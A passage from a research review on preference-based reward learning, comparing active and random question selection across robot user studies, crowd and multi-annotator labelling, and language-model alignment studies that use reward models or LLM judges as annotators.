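Zhou and Biyik attribute the result to the number of annotators. If crowd workers want different things, their answers may fit several distinct reward functions, but the bell curve in PreferenceEKF has only one peak. The single peak can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in an ensemble can settle on different solutions, and the ensemble's active version didn't beat random selection either. A more basic limit is that all five learners assume a single reward function behind everyone's answers, so they treat a disagreement between two workers as one person making a mistake.

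The paper doesn't test this explanation against the alternatives. It reports no measure of agreement among the workers and no results for individual workers. The workers' answers could also be hard to predict if they all agreed on a standard that differed from the true reward and that the network couldn't easily represent. Metcalf and colleagues found signs of such a shared standard in their experiment with a walking robot.

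More runs would be the easiest improvement. The human answers already exist, so repeating the experiment a hundred times would take computing time but no new participants.

### Ten people teach a robot golf

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) compared active and random question selection with real people in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, and found that active selection did better. Their volunteers taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person first assigned the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and had to learn which combinations of shot speed and angle the person preferred.

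The researchers compared three learners. Two modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a method that predicts similar rewards for similar shots and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. One of these chose its questions by information gain and the other at random. The third learner also used information gain, but modelled the reward as a weighted sum of speed and angle. Such a reward is always highest at the edge of the robot's range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

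Every volunteer compared 50 pairs of shots. Each learner received the answers to 15 of them, and the researchers kept five random pairs for testing. They shuffled the pairs so that nobody could tell which learner had chosen which. At the end, the robot played each learner's best shot and the volunteer rated it from 1 to 9. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Learner | Questions | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
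|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Active | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Weighted sum | Active | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

With the Gaussian process, active selection beat random selection by 12 percentage points in accuracy and 1.8 points in the rating, and both differences were significant at the 5% level. This is direct evidence that it can do so when people answer.

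The study was small, however. Ten people answered five test questions each, and of those 50 answers the active learner correctly predicted 37 and the random learner 31, a difference of only six. The ratings make the accuracy gain more credible because they measured whether people liked what the robot did, rather than how well their answers were predicted, and they also favored the active learner.

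The choice of test questions in the golf study also strengthens its result. Bıyık and colleagues warn that in their simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, the apparent gain from active selection depends heavily on the test set. Most random movements in those tasks are uninteresting, such as the car creeping back and forth or the robot missing the object. If the test set contains mostly such movements, random selection can look as good as active selection or better, because random questions come from the same mix. For the simulations, they therefore built a more varied test set by rejecting any movement too similar to one already included. The golf study used random test pairs, which by this reasoning should have helped the random learner if they helped either.

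The same warning may apply to the experiment with crowd labels. If its test pairs came from the same random mix as its pool, the score gave most weight to the kinds of pairs that random selection picks. This would reduce the measured gain with both simulated and human labels, so it can't explain why the ensemble had an advantage with only one kind of label.

The third learner in the golf study also learned from people's answers, but its reward model, a weighted sum, was wrong. It chose questions by information gain, but kept selecting shots at the edges of the range, where its formula placed the best ones. Its predictions were no better than those of the Gaussian process with random questions, and people liked its best shot less. The study had no weighted-sum learner with random questions, so the model alone could explain the poor result. Still, the result is consistent with the simulations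 in which active selection left parts of the pool unexplored.

#### Why the simulated and human gains can't be subtracted

The golf study and its simulations together test active and random selection with both simulated and human answers, but they don't show how much the gain from active selection changes when people answer. The researchers ran the simulations on driving and tossing, with up to 200 questions per run, while people answered only about golf, where the gain was 12 points. The researchers also report the simulated results only as curves, which show that active selection learned much faster than random selection. They describe the human results as consistent with this.

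The simulated people were also matched labellers. Their answers followed the formula

P(A over B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. This is the probit model, which gives an S-shaped curve very similar to Bradley-Terry. The learner assumed the same model. The gain in the golf study shows that active selection doesn't depend entirely on such a match, at least on a task this simple.

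### Easier than what?

Two other user studies with favourable results did not include random questions for comparison. In one of them, from 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal.

Volume removal looks for the answer that will rule out the most reward functions. "Volume" here means the total weight of the candidates that an answer eliminates. If the candidates' average prediction that A beats B is p, the expected volume removed is

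1 − p² − (1 − p)²

The score is largest, at 0.5, when p is 0.5. Like entropy, it depends only on the average prediction, so it doesn't favour questions that people can answer.

Volume removal gives two identical clips the top score, because every candidate reward function predicts a 50% chance that either clip will be chosen. The researchers argue that the method had worked in practice only because the optimisation usually got stuck before it found such a pair. Even so, the questions it found were often hard to answer.

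Fifteen people answered questions about the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person first ranked the task's features, which the researchers hoped would keep their answers consistent. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On driving and tossing, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour the robot had learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers didn't ask about final behaviour on the real arm, because computing it would have taken too long.

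This is good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but a method can improve a great deal on volume removal without being much better than random selection. Volume removal favors questions that people can't answer, while random selection picks them only by chance. Information gain would probably have had a smaller advantage in ease over random questions, since in the simulations random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did.

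The comparison is also between two active methods that use the same model of how people answer. If that model was wrong, both methods shared the error, though it may not have affected them equally.

#### Active questions against demonstrations

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) reports the same comparison of information gain and volume removal, and a separate study in which 15 people trained a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Participants steered the robot through five demonstrations in one condition, and in the other gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal.

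Participants thought that the robot did the task better after the questions, and more of them wanted to use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). But many had trouble steering the robot with a keyboard, and some of the rewards learned from demonstrations made the robot avoid the obstacle so strongly that it didn't reach for the goal. The result shows that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations, but fifteen random comparisons might have done so too.

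A count of labels also leaves out the time participants spent waiting. In this study, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Over 15 questions, they waited about 11 minutes, nearly all of which random selection would have avoided. Despite their trouble with the keyboard, participants didn't rate the system with questions as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Researchers can shorten the wait by using a faster learner or by scoring a fixed set of candidates, as Bıyık and colleagues did when they compared information gain with volume removal. Zhou and Biyik still reported that active selection took 22% more computing time than random selection with PreferenceEKF and 37% more with last-layer sampling.

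If researchers want to save people's time, a fair test would give active and random selection the same number of minutes instead of the same number of answers. A learner that asks random questions without pausing could then collect more labels.

### A better starting point for an active learner

The user study by Merker and colleagues compared two starting beliefs for an active learner. The learner begins with demonstrations in which the person neglected some features of the task, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a laptop. A standard active learner treats that neglect as evidence that those features don't matter, and uses its first questions to correct the mistake. The new method tries to identify the neglected features and erases the learner's beliefs about them. Information gain then selects questions about those features, because the learner is most uncertain about them.

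The headline figure of 30.8% is the largest improvement over the standard active learner in the simulations. It occurred after four questions, on the task with the stove, when the demonstrations had neglected two particular features. The average improvement across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

In the user study, each of the twelve participants tried the standard and the new starting beliefs, both with and without an explanation that named the neglected feature and asked them to focus on it. The new beliefs led to much better rewards after ten questions (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001). The explanations also helped (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001), and each change helped more when combined with the other. However, the researchers gave the learner the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the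 method would work with people if the robot had to work out that list itself. In the simulations, mistakes in the list made the learner start from a worse position.

The researchers tested both ideas with simulated people before real ones, which makes the study a useful check on simulation. The simulations correctly predicted that the new starting beliefs would help, but they were less accurate about explanations. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, simulated explanations helped the new method at first, but its performance declined as the questions continued. With the standard starting beliefs, the learner eventually did worse with explanations than without them. Real participants, who also had one neglected feature per task, gave clearly better information with explanations after ten questions.

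One possible reason is that the simulated person followed the explanation completely and ignored every feature it didn't name, so the answers no longer showed how to balance the named feature against the rest. Real people may have followed the explanation less strictly. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to weigh all the features. The comparison isn't exact, because the decline in the simulations may have come mostly after the tenth question. But it suggests that a simulation can correctly predict the effect of changing the learner and still mispredict the effect of a change that depends on how people respond.

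Adding random selection to the user study would have been feasible. Each condition took 20 answers per person, so a random-selection condition with twelve participants would have needed 240 more answers.

### Two human random arms with different answers

The crowd experiment and the golf study differ in so many ways that their results don't really contradict each other. In the golf study, the learner built a separate model for each person, who had written down a score for every target before starting. The reward depended on two numbers, and the learner could represent almost any pattern of preferences over them. In the crowd experiment, all the workers' answers went into a single model. The workers judged complex movements of robots and robot hands, and each answered according to what they thought the task required.

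These differences suggest that active selection is more likely to keep its advantage when one consistent person answers, the goal is clear and the learner can represent the reward. That fits the simulations, in which the gain persisted despite random errors but shrank or reversed when the learner's model couldn't represent how people decide. But one study on each side isn't enough to tell which of the differences matters.

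Erdem Bıyık co-wrote both papers, as well as the 2019 and 2021 studies. He helped develop active selection by information gain and also reported the null result, so the disagreement probably isn't due to researchers favouring their own conclusions.

A golf study with more people would be the most direct next step, especially if researchers also simulated the golf task. They could use each volunteer's target scores as the true reward of a simulated counterpart, give both the same pool of shots, and compare how much active selection improves on random selection for each. To test the crowd explanation, they could then train a single model on all the volunteers' answers. If the gain disappeared only when the answers were combined, differences between people would be the likely cause.

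The table covers robotics and game-playing studies in which people answered questions or gave labels. Ibarz and colleagues used random selection when people gave the labels, and probably tried selection by disagreement only with simulated labels.

| Study | Active, simulated | Random, simulated | Active, people | Random, people | What the human part compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | yes | yes | yes | yes | Active and random questions: no gain |
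| Bıyık and colleagues, 2020 | yes | yes | yes | yes | Active and random questions: accuracy 0.12 higher with active |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | yes | yes | yes | no | Information gain and volume removal |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2021, reaching task | yes | no | yes | no | Active questions and demonstrations |
| Merker and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | Two starting beliefs, with and without explanations |
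| Metcalf and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | Human and simulated labels |
| Ghosal and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | Fitted and default β |
| Ibarz and colleagues | yes | yes | probably not | yes | Human and simulated labels |

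## What changes when the labels come from many different people?

Most reward-learning systems pool the answers of many people and fit one reward function to them, as if a single person had answered. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three projects pooled answers this way when training language models on human feedback, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

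That disagreement arises partly because people who share a goal differ in how reliably they answer, and partly because people who answer carefully can still want different things. Zhou and Biyik suspected that differing preferences explained their null result with crowd labels, but they left algorithms that learn from several annotators to future work.

### Same goal, different reliability

Suppose everyone has the same reward function, but half the labellers have β = 3 and half have β = 0.3. On pairs with a reward gap of 1, the careful half picks the better option 95% of the time and the careless half 57%, so 76% of the pooled answers are right. A single labeller with β = 1.17 would also be right 76% of the time. On pairs with a gap of 3, 86% of the pooled answers are right, which corresponds to β = 0.59, so no single β fits both kinds of pair.

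A learner that fitted β on the close pairs would predict 97% accuracy on the wide ones, but the actual accuracy is 86%. Information gain tends to be higher for wide pairs, so the learner would overestimate accuracy on the pairs it tends to choose.

A single β also gives each answer the wrong weight. If two hypotheses predict opposite winners by a gap of 1, an answer from a careful labeller should shift the odds between them by a factor of 20, and an answer from a careless one by a factor of 1.35. With β = 1.17, the learner shifts the odds by a factor of 3.2 for either. If the two labellers contradict each other, their answers cancel out, although the odds should be 15 to 1 in favour of the careful labeller's choice.

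### Different goals

Suppose 60% of a group always prefer a fast robot movement, A, and 40% always prefer a cautious one, B. Each question goes to a random member of the group, and the learner doesn't record who answered. The table shows results for a learner that starts out considering every share of answers for A, from 0 to 100%, equally likely.

| Labels on this pair | Average prediction for A | Entropy | Variance | Information gain |
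|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.083 | 0.28 bits |
| 10, of which 6 for A | 58% | 0.98 bits | 0.019 | 0.06 bits |
| 100, of which 60 for A | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.002 | 0.007 bits |

The entropy settles at 0.97 bits however many labels the researchers collect, so a learner that selects by entropy keeps choosing this pair. It would choose it even over a pair on which half its models predict 95% and half predict 45%. Those predictions average 70%, which gives an entropy of only 0.88 bits, but a label for that pair would provide an expected 0.24 bits of information. Information gain and disagreement both fall towards zero as the learner's models converge on 60%, so a learner that uses either score moves on to other pairs.

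However, it moves on with a wrong conclusion. At β = 1, a 60% share means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. That gap describes a person who slightly prefers A and picks B four times in ten, but nobody in the group is like that. Asking the same person twice would expose the mistake. Someone with a gap of 0.41 would give the same answer both times only 52% of the time, while every member of this group would repeat their answer. Anonymous labels hide the difference, because two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time whether they come from this group or from one where everyone has a gap of 0.41.

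The error spreads to other pairs. Suppose there is a third movement, C, and the majority ranks the three A, B, C while the minority ranks them in reverse. In the pooled answers, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 60% of the time each. As with B-Pref's Mistake teacher, no single reward function fits all three percentages, because one that fits the first two predicts 69% for A over C.

Pooling answers also hides how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the majority gains 5 from A and the minority loses 10, B has the higher average reward. If the majority instead gains 10 and the minority loses 5, A has the higher average reward. With β = 1, about 60% of the answers favour A in both cases. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that without information about the annotators, no algorithm can learn the ranking of options by average reward across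 different types of people. Better questions can't get around this limit, because the learner has no record of who answered.

### Choosing whom to ask

When people share a goal, a learner that knows how reliable each of them is can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. This idea appeared earlier in classification, where a program sorts items into categories. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, compared about 60 active learning strategies that drop at least one idealised assumption, such as a single annotator who is always right.

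In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the learner chooses which teacher to ask for each comparison. It is Bayesian and knows every teacher's rationality parameter, β, in advance. At each step it draws a random pair and asks the teacher whose answer it expects to leave its beliefs most accurate. It measures accuracy either by the squared distance between its beliefs and the true reward weights or by the probability it gives to those weights.

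The most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. The table gives the information gain from one answer in two invented situations.

| What the learner doesn't know | Teacher with β = 1 | Teacher with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better, by a gap of 1 | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Whether A is better by 0.5 or by 2 | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

One answer from the reliable teacher shows the learner which option is better. Once the learner knows that A is better, further answers from this teacher add almost nothing, because the teacher picks A whether the gap between the options is small or large. The less reliable teacher picks B 38% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 12% of the time if it is 2, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

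Barnett and colleagues tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. The 21 simulated teachers had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 runs of 100 questions, choosing the teacher by expected accuracy beat choosing a teacher at random, always asking the most reliable teacher, and always asking the teacher with β = 1. The learner mostly asked reliable teachers at first and less reliable ones later, consistent with the calculation above.

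This result depends heavily on the noise formula. A learner can infer the size of a gap from people's mistakes only if they make more of them as the gap shrinks. If a teacher errs at a constant rate, like B-Pref's Mistake teacher, the learner would conclude that every gap is the same size. The simulated teachers were matched labellers, so this weakness couldn't show up in the experiment. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann models leave out systematic biases and that a real learner may not know β. The questions were random in every condition, so the experiment measured the gain from choosing people but not the gain from choosing questions.

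### Deciding when an answer is worth its price

Freedman and colleagues add query costs and a task for the system to do between queries. Their Hidden Utility Bandit consists of items with hidden values, actions that each have some probability of producing each item, and teachers who share one set of values but differ in β and price. At every step the system either takes an action, earning the resulting item's value without seeing it, or pays a teacher to compare two random items. Their solution, Active Teacher Selection, simulates many possible futures from its current beliefs and picks the step with the highest expected total, whereas the method of Barnett and colleagues looks only one answer ahead.

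In the main test, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask any of three professors which types of paper are more relevant. The professors' β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking uses up a step that could have gone to a recommendation, but has no other penalty. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the task 25 times each, with 1,000 steps per run. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. A variant that chose when to ask, but was assigned a professor at random, earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference.

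The comparison favors the method in two ways. First, its other rivals asked questions only for a fixed period of 50 to 200 steps, and they learned only from the middle professor. In the paper's example, where scores run from 1 to 8, that professor picks the more relevant type at most 51.7% of the time. Second, the gap between the professors is extreme. Two of the three answer practically at random, so a system gains a lot just by avoiding them.

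The example is also meant to show that the noisy professor can be more informative, which is true in principle. To choose between two conferences, the program must know whether one type of paper beats another by 3 points or by 1. The professor with β = 50 would give the same answer in both cases, while the professor with β = 0.01 would choose the better type 50.7% of the time in the first case and 50.2% in the second. But each of the noisy professor's answers gives only about 0.00002 bits, so 1,000 of them would barely help.

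Neither experiment used human comparisons, and only the second, on vaccine trials, used any real data. Its "teachers" were a symptom survey, an antigen test and a laboratory PCR test for COVID-19. The teachers' prices and error rates came from published sources, but Freedman and colleagues made up the vaccines' effects and the value of each symptom, and generated the test results with the Boltzmann formula. Active Teacher Selection found the best vaccine with few tests. A program that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more reward, but it never learned which vaccine worked.

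The researchers also estimate β instead of assuming it. They have each teacher judge the same pair repeatedly and infer β from how often the teacher picks the better option. In 100 simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. The estimate is accurate enough to tell a good teacher from a bad one, but it isn't precise.

Estimating reliability this way assumes that everyone agrees on which option is better. In the 60/40 group, a minority member who consistently picks B would look less reliable than someone who guesses. A learner that avoids this person will get more uniform labels and may seem to improve. Freedman and colleagues restrict their method to teachers with shared values, and warn that biased estimates could lead a system to ask some groups less often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical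 review, points out another problem with many such methods, which is that they assume a person is equally expert on every subject. It also describes a newer approach that chooses conversations and annotators together.

### Conflict as random flips

In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Páez Franco (2024) compared active and random selection under what he calls conflicting feedback. A program labelled pairs of clips by the Bradley-Terry formula and then reversed each preference with a fixed probability. He tested probabilities from 0 to 100%. Active selection chose pairs based on disagreement among three reward models. An agent then trained on the learned reward, and the thesis reports the agent's true reward, averaged over three random seeds.

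| Lunar Lander, final true reward | Active | Random | Active gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversals | −989 | −2,210 | +1,221 |
| With reversals | about −30,000 | about −18,000 | about −12,000 |

Active selection did better than random selection on clean labels but lost much more performance when labels conflicted. The pattern differed on Pendulum, a simpler task in which the agent swings a pole upright. Active selection also did better there without reversals, scoring about −11,500 against −14,550, but 25% reversals did not detectably harm it (p = 0.476) and significantly harmed random selection. On a walking task, random selection seemed to cope better at 75% reversals. The thesis tests each method only against its own result without reversals, not active against random, and three seeds are weak evidence for any difference between the two.

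Reversing labels at random resembles one kind of disagreement. If 40% of a group want the exact opposite of the rest, and each question goes to a random member, the pooled labels look like the majority's labels with 40% of them reversed. Real groups rarely split like this. People who disagree about speed will probably still agree that the robot shouldn't fall over. An active learner can find the pairs on which they differ, but it can't find such pairs when labels are reversed at random, because a reversal is equally likely on every pair.

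The thesis doesn't state how many labels were reversed in the runs that ended near −30,000 and −18,000, which makes these scores hard to interpret. Labels carry no information when 50% are reversed, and above that they consistently reward the wrong behaviour, so a method that learns faster ends up with a worse score. If the figures come from 75% or 100% reversals, the larger fall under active selection could mean that it learned efficiently.

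### A separate reward for each person

If a learner records who gave each answer, it doesn't have to fit one reward function to everyone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of basic reward functions from the whole group and gives each person their own weighted mix of them. The learner then needs only a few comparisons from a new person, because it has only a few weights to find.

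The most informative questions also change. Suppose 60% of a group are known to want speed and 40% caution, and the learner must infer which a new member wants. Asking this person to compare A and B yields 0.97 bits, because the answer reveals their preference. The same comparison gave the learner with anonymous labels 0.007 bits. A comparison on which both sides agree gives no information about this person.

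In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), the learner starts by assuming that a new user is equally likely to resemble any of the people in its data. It then asks the user about pairs of screens, using information gain to choose pairs that will show whom the user resembles most, and predicts the user's preferences from those people's labels.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a related idea on people. Its method asks each user to make a few comparisons, then picks a response or an image for that user. The improvements found with simulated users carried over to human ones. But the random baseline appears to pick the final response at random, rather than asking for random comparisons and learning from the answers. Beating this baseline shows that asking users for comparisons helps, but not that the choice of comparisons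 matters.

The golf study compared active and random questions, but only with one volunteer at a time. There seems to be no such comparison in reward learning for learners that combine answers from several identified people. The closest evidence comes from text labelling, where people assign categories instead of comparing two options.

### Identified annotators in text labelling

Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, had nine or ten crowd workers label the same 3,000 texts from each of three collections. The workers could refuse to answer. Every text also had an official category, so the researchers could check each label. They then tested eight methods that chose texts, and in some cases workers, from the stored answers. Two of these methods give each text to a random worker and differ only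 in how they choose texts, one at random and the other by entropy. The table shows how often the workers gave a correct label, calculated from the paper's average counts.

| Collection | Texts chosen at random | Texts chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

In all three collections, people gave fewer correct answers to the questions the active method preferred. The differences are small compared with the variation between rounds, but they come from real human answers and are in the direction the theory predicts. A simulated labeller with a constant error rate would have shown no difference.

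The effect on the trained classifiers is less clear. The researchers describe the entropy method's results on news articles as poor. On consumer complaints, they write that every method significantly outperformed random selection, but their test gives p = 0.47 for entropy. Each result averages only three runs, and accuracy on the news articles hardly changed with new labels, because the classifier had already trained on 500 correct ones.

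Asking several workers to label the same text usually worked better than looking for the single best worker. On film plots, the most successful method had workers label only four texts per round and got three correct labels, while the least successful had them label 28 and got 13. Asking several workers couldn't help with the 89 news articles that every worker mislabelled. One of these, about currency traders, is officially world news, but nine of ten workers filed it under business.

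Totakura and colleagues also replaced the workers with ten machine-learning models, the usual way to simulate annotators in this field. On news articles, this made active methods look worse than they were with people. Most methods stagnated or got worse, and two of the best peaked at about 88% accuracy instead of over 89%. This is likely because the researchers had trained the simulated annotators on the same 500 texts as the classifier, so their labels gave it little new information.

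Those texts have official answers, so the workers differed mainly in reliability. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) used stored labels for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a comment is dehumanising. Its classifier predicts how opinion on a text is divided. The experiments paired each of two ways of choosing texts, at random and by entropy, with each of four ways of choosing the annotator.

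On the comments about dehumanisation, which people disagreed on strongly, random selection produced its best model after using 50% of the labels. Entropy selection produced its best model after using 92%, and that model was no better. (This isn't a pure measure of speed, because the best model can come late when a learner is still improving slowly.) On tweets about moral values, entropy selection had a small advantage in the number of labels used, but its predictions for individual annotators got worse early in training. The researchers explain that it kept requesting more labels for the same texts to reduce entropy that came from lasting disagreement, as we would expect from the 60/40 example.

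Choosing the annotator helped most when each text had many annotators to choose from. On 990 chatbot conversations with about 73 labels each, choosing the person whose previously labeled texts were least like the new one raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 53.2 to 61.0. On the other two collections, with three or four labels per text, the choice made little difference. The chatbot experiment couldn't test whether choosing texts helps, because each round was large enough to include every training conversation.

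Information gain should avoid the problem that entropy has, but it has others. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), a classifier learned to recognise emotions in text, with three runs for each selection method. Accuracy collapsed under information gain and stayed stable under entropy and random selection. The paper attributes the collapse to choosing texts in batches without checking that they differed from one another, which filled the batches with rare emotions. A learner that updates after every answer, as most learners in the robot studies do, would avoid part of this problem.

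## What takes the place of people in language-model studies?

Researchers who simulate a robot write its true reward function themselves, so a program can calculate which of two clips is better. Nobody can write a function that correctly scores every answer to every question, so tests of active selection on language models need another source of labels. Researchers mostly use one of three substitutes for a live human annotator: a trained reward model whose scores count as the truth, a language model that reads two responses and picks one, or a stored dataset of human comparisons whose labels stay hidden until the learner queries them.

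Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) used a reward model as the annotator in *Reviving The Classics*, and Zhao and Jun (2026) replayed stored answers in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*. Both studies' results favour active selection. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no benefit from it with labels from reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

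| Study | Who labels | Who evaluates | Number of labels | Random arm | Active gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | The same reward model | Batches of 125 to 1,000 | Yes | Positive for the two best rules, shown as curves |
| Zhao and Jun | Stored answers, mainly human | Held-out stored answers and two reward models | Batches of 50 | Yes | Positive, shown as curves |
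| Oh and colleagues | Reward models or GPT-5 models | The model that gave the labels | About 10,000 per run | Yes | Between −0.37 and +0.23 in win rate |

### A reward model treated as the truth

A reward model for text is usually a language model that researchers have fitted to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and it outputs one number per response. Researchers call it a golden reward model when they treat its scores as the true rewards. Shen and colleagues used golden models to label responses to prompts from two public datasets by the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. The learner, a small neural network, then chose a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs for labelling. It took embeddings as input, which are lists of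 numbers in which a language model summarises a prompt and its response.

The researchers also used the golden model to test the learner. For each test prompt, they compared the learner's ranking of 500 responses with the golden model's ranking, and looked up the golden model's score for the response the learner ranked highest.

They compared random selection with seven scoring rules, with five runs per condition. The two best rules came from classical experimental design and rely on Fisher information, which measures how tightly a set of answers would pin down the weights in the network's final layer:

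Fisher information = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d is the difference between the two responses in the features that feed the final layer, and p is the predicted probability that one beats the other. The rule selects a batch that makes the determinant of this matrix large, which favours pairs that differ from each other in many directions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. The rule therefore favours pairs of responses with very different features but similar predicted rewards. It outperformed the other methods, including a batch version of information gain, on both datasets and with embeddings from three language models, and its results were more stable.

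Like the learner, this labeller turns text into features, gives each response a single score, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula. It is unclear whether they also share a noise level, because the description of the labelling step doesn't specify how the researchers turned golden scores into choices. If the higher score always won, the labeller was a noiseless oracle. On a pair with a reward gap of 0.2, the learner's formula would then have given a 55% chance of a correct answer, while the labeller would have answered correctly every time. If the researchers instead drew winners using Bradley-Terry probabilities, it was a matched labeller.

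The golden model leaves out disagreement between people, even if it was trained on answers from people who disagreed. In the group from the previous section, 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. A reward model fitted to their pooled answers gives A a lead of 0.41. If that model then labels pairs by picking the higher score, it chooses A every time, and the labels no longer reflect the 40% who prefer B. This could matter a good deal for this selection rule. When two responses differ greatly in kind but are about equally good, such as a blunt answer and a tactful one, people's choice between them probably depends on their priorities.

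A reward model can also make comparisons that a person might find difficult. In one version of their experiment, Shen and colleagues let the learner compare responses to different prompts. Every method became more efficient, and entropy-based selection improved most. A golden model can always make such a comparison because each response has a score, but a person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a fair explanation of tax law. If the golden model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its comparisons across prompts are not based on any human judgments of that kind.

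### A language model as judge

Stored labels and slow annotators both work poorly for online training, in which the language model keeps writing new responses and learns from comparisons between them. Oh and colleagues studied an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to those rewards, so the learner relies on the usual assumption about noise.

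The labels came from three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. Of the reward models, DeBERTa is weak, Skywork is strong, and Beaver specialises in safety. Each GPT-5 model received a prompt, two responses and a list of criteria, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and had to return the number of the better response.

A judge of this kind may have been pretrained on much of the same text as the learner and may miss some of the same things, although its errors don't come from the learner's noise formula. The Skywork reward model, for example, is built on Qwen3 and was used to train a smaller Qwen3, among other models. The judge here also had to pick a winner, so its labels include no ties or refusals. And unless researchers build in variation, as some do with simulated annotators, one judge with one set of instructions replaces a group of people.

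Each run took 625 steps with 64 pairs per step and used each pair four times, so it needed about 10,000 labels. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then chose from those the pairs with the largest reward gap by the model's own estimate. After training, the judge compared the model's responses with those of the starting model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's response. The table shows the active method's gain in win rate on the harmlessness prompts, calculated from the paper's averages over three runs.

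| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Beaver | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Skywork | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.07 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

Every row uses the same prompts and trained models, but active selection looks helpful with two of the judges, neutral with Skywork and harmful with GPT-5-mini. The evidence for most of this pattern is weak, because the three large gains come from conditions in which the results of random selection varied widely between runs. With DeBERTa and Llama, random selection had a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.39, which is consistent with two runs near 0.96 and one near 0.29. Active selection may have gained 0.23 there by avoiding a single failed run.

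The loss of 0.19 with GPT-5-mini is much more reliable, since the standard deviations were about 0.01. Active selection also had a lower win rate than random selection in the other five comparisons with GPT-5 judges, three of them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, although Oh and colleagues describe their overall result as a negligible improvement. The judge may not be the only cause, because the researchers used a lower learning rate in at least some of the GPT-5 runs. Model size, candidate pools and strong pretrained models also affect the gain, so a null result here is not evidence about labellers alone.

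This active method might have compared better with random selection if people had labeled the pairs. It picks pairs that the model rates as far apart, and if those ratings are roughly right, people would find the pairs easy to judge. They would make most of their mistakes on the closer pairs that random selection includes. The researchers didn't test this.

Active selection can also succeed with a language model as annotator. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had a large language model compare one pair of responses per prompt. Their two new selection rules also look for large predicted gaps in reward. One draws two random samples from the learner's beliefs about the rewards, then pairs the highest-reward response in one sample with the lowest-reward response in the other. The new rules outperformed random selection and several older methods, and matched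 or beat earlier ways of building such datasets with as little as a sixth of the data. Both studies used language models as annotators and favoured wide gaps, so the kind of annotator can't by itself explain why their results differ.

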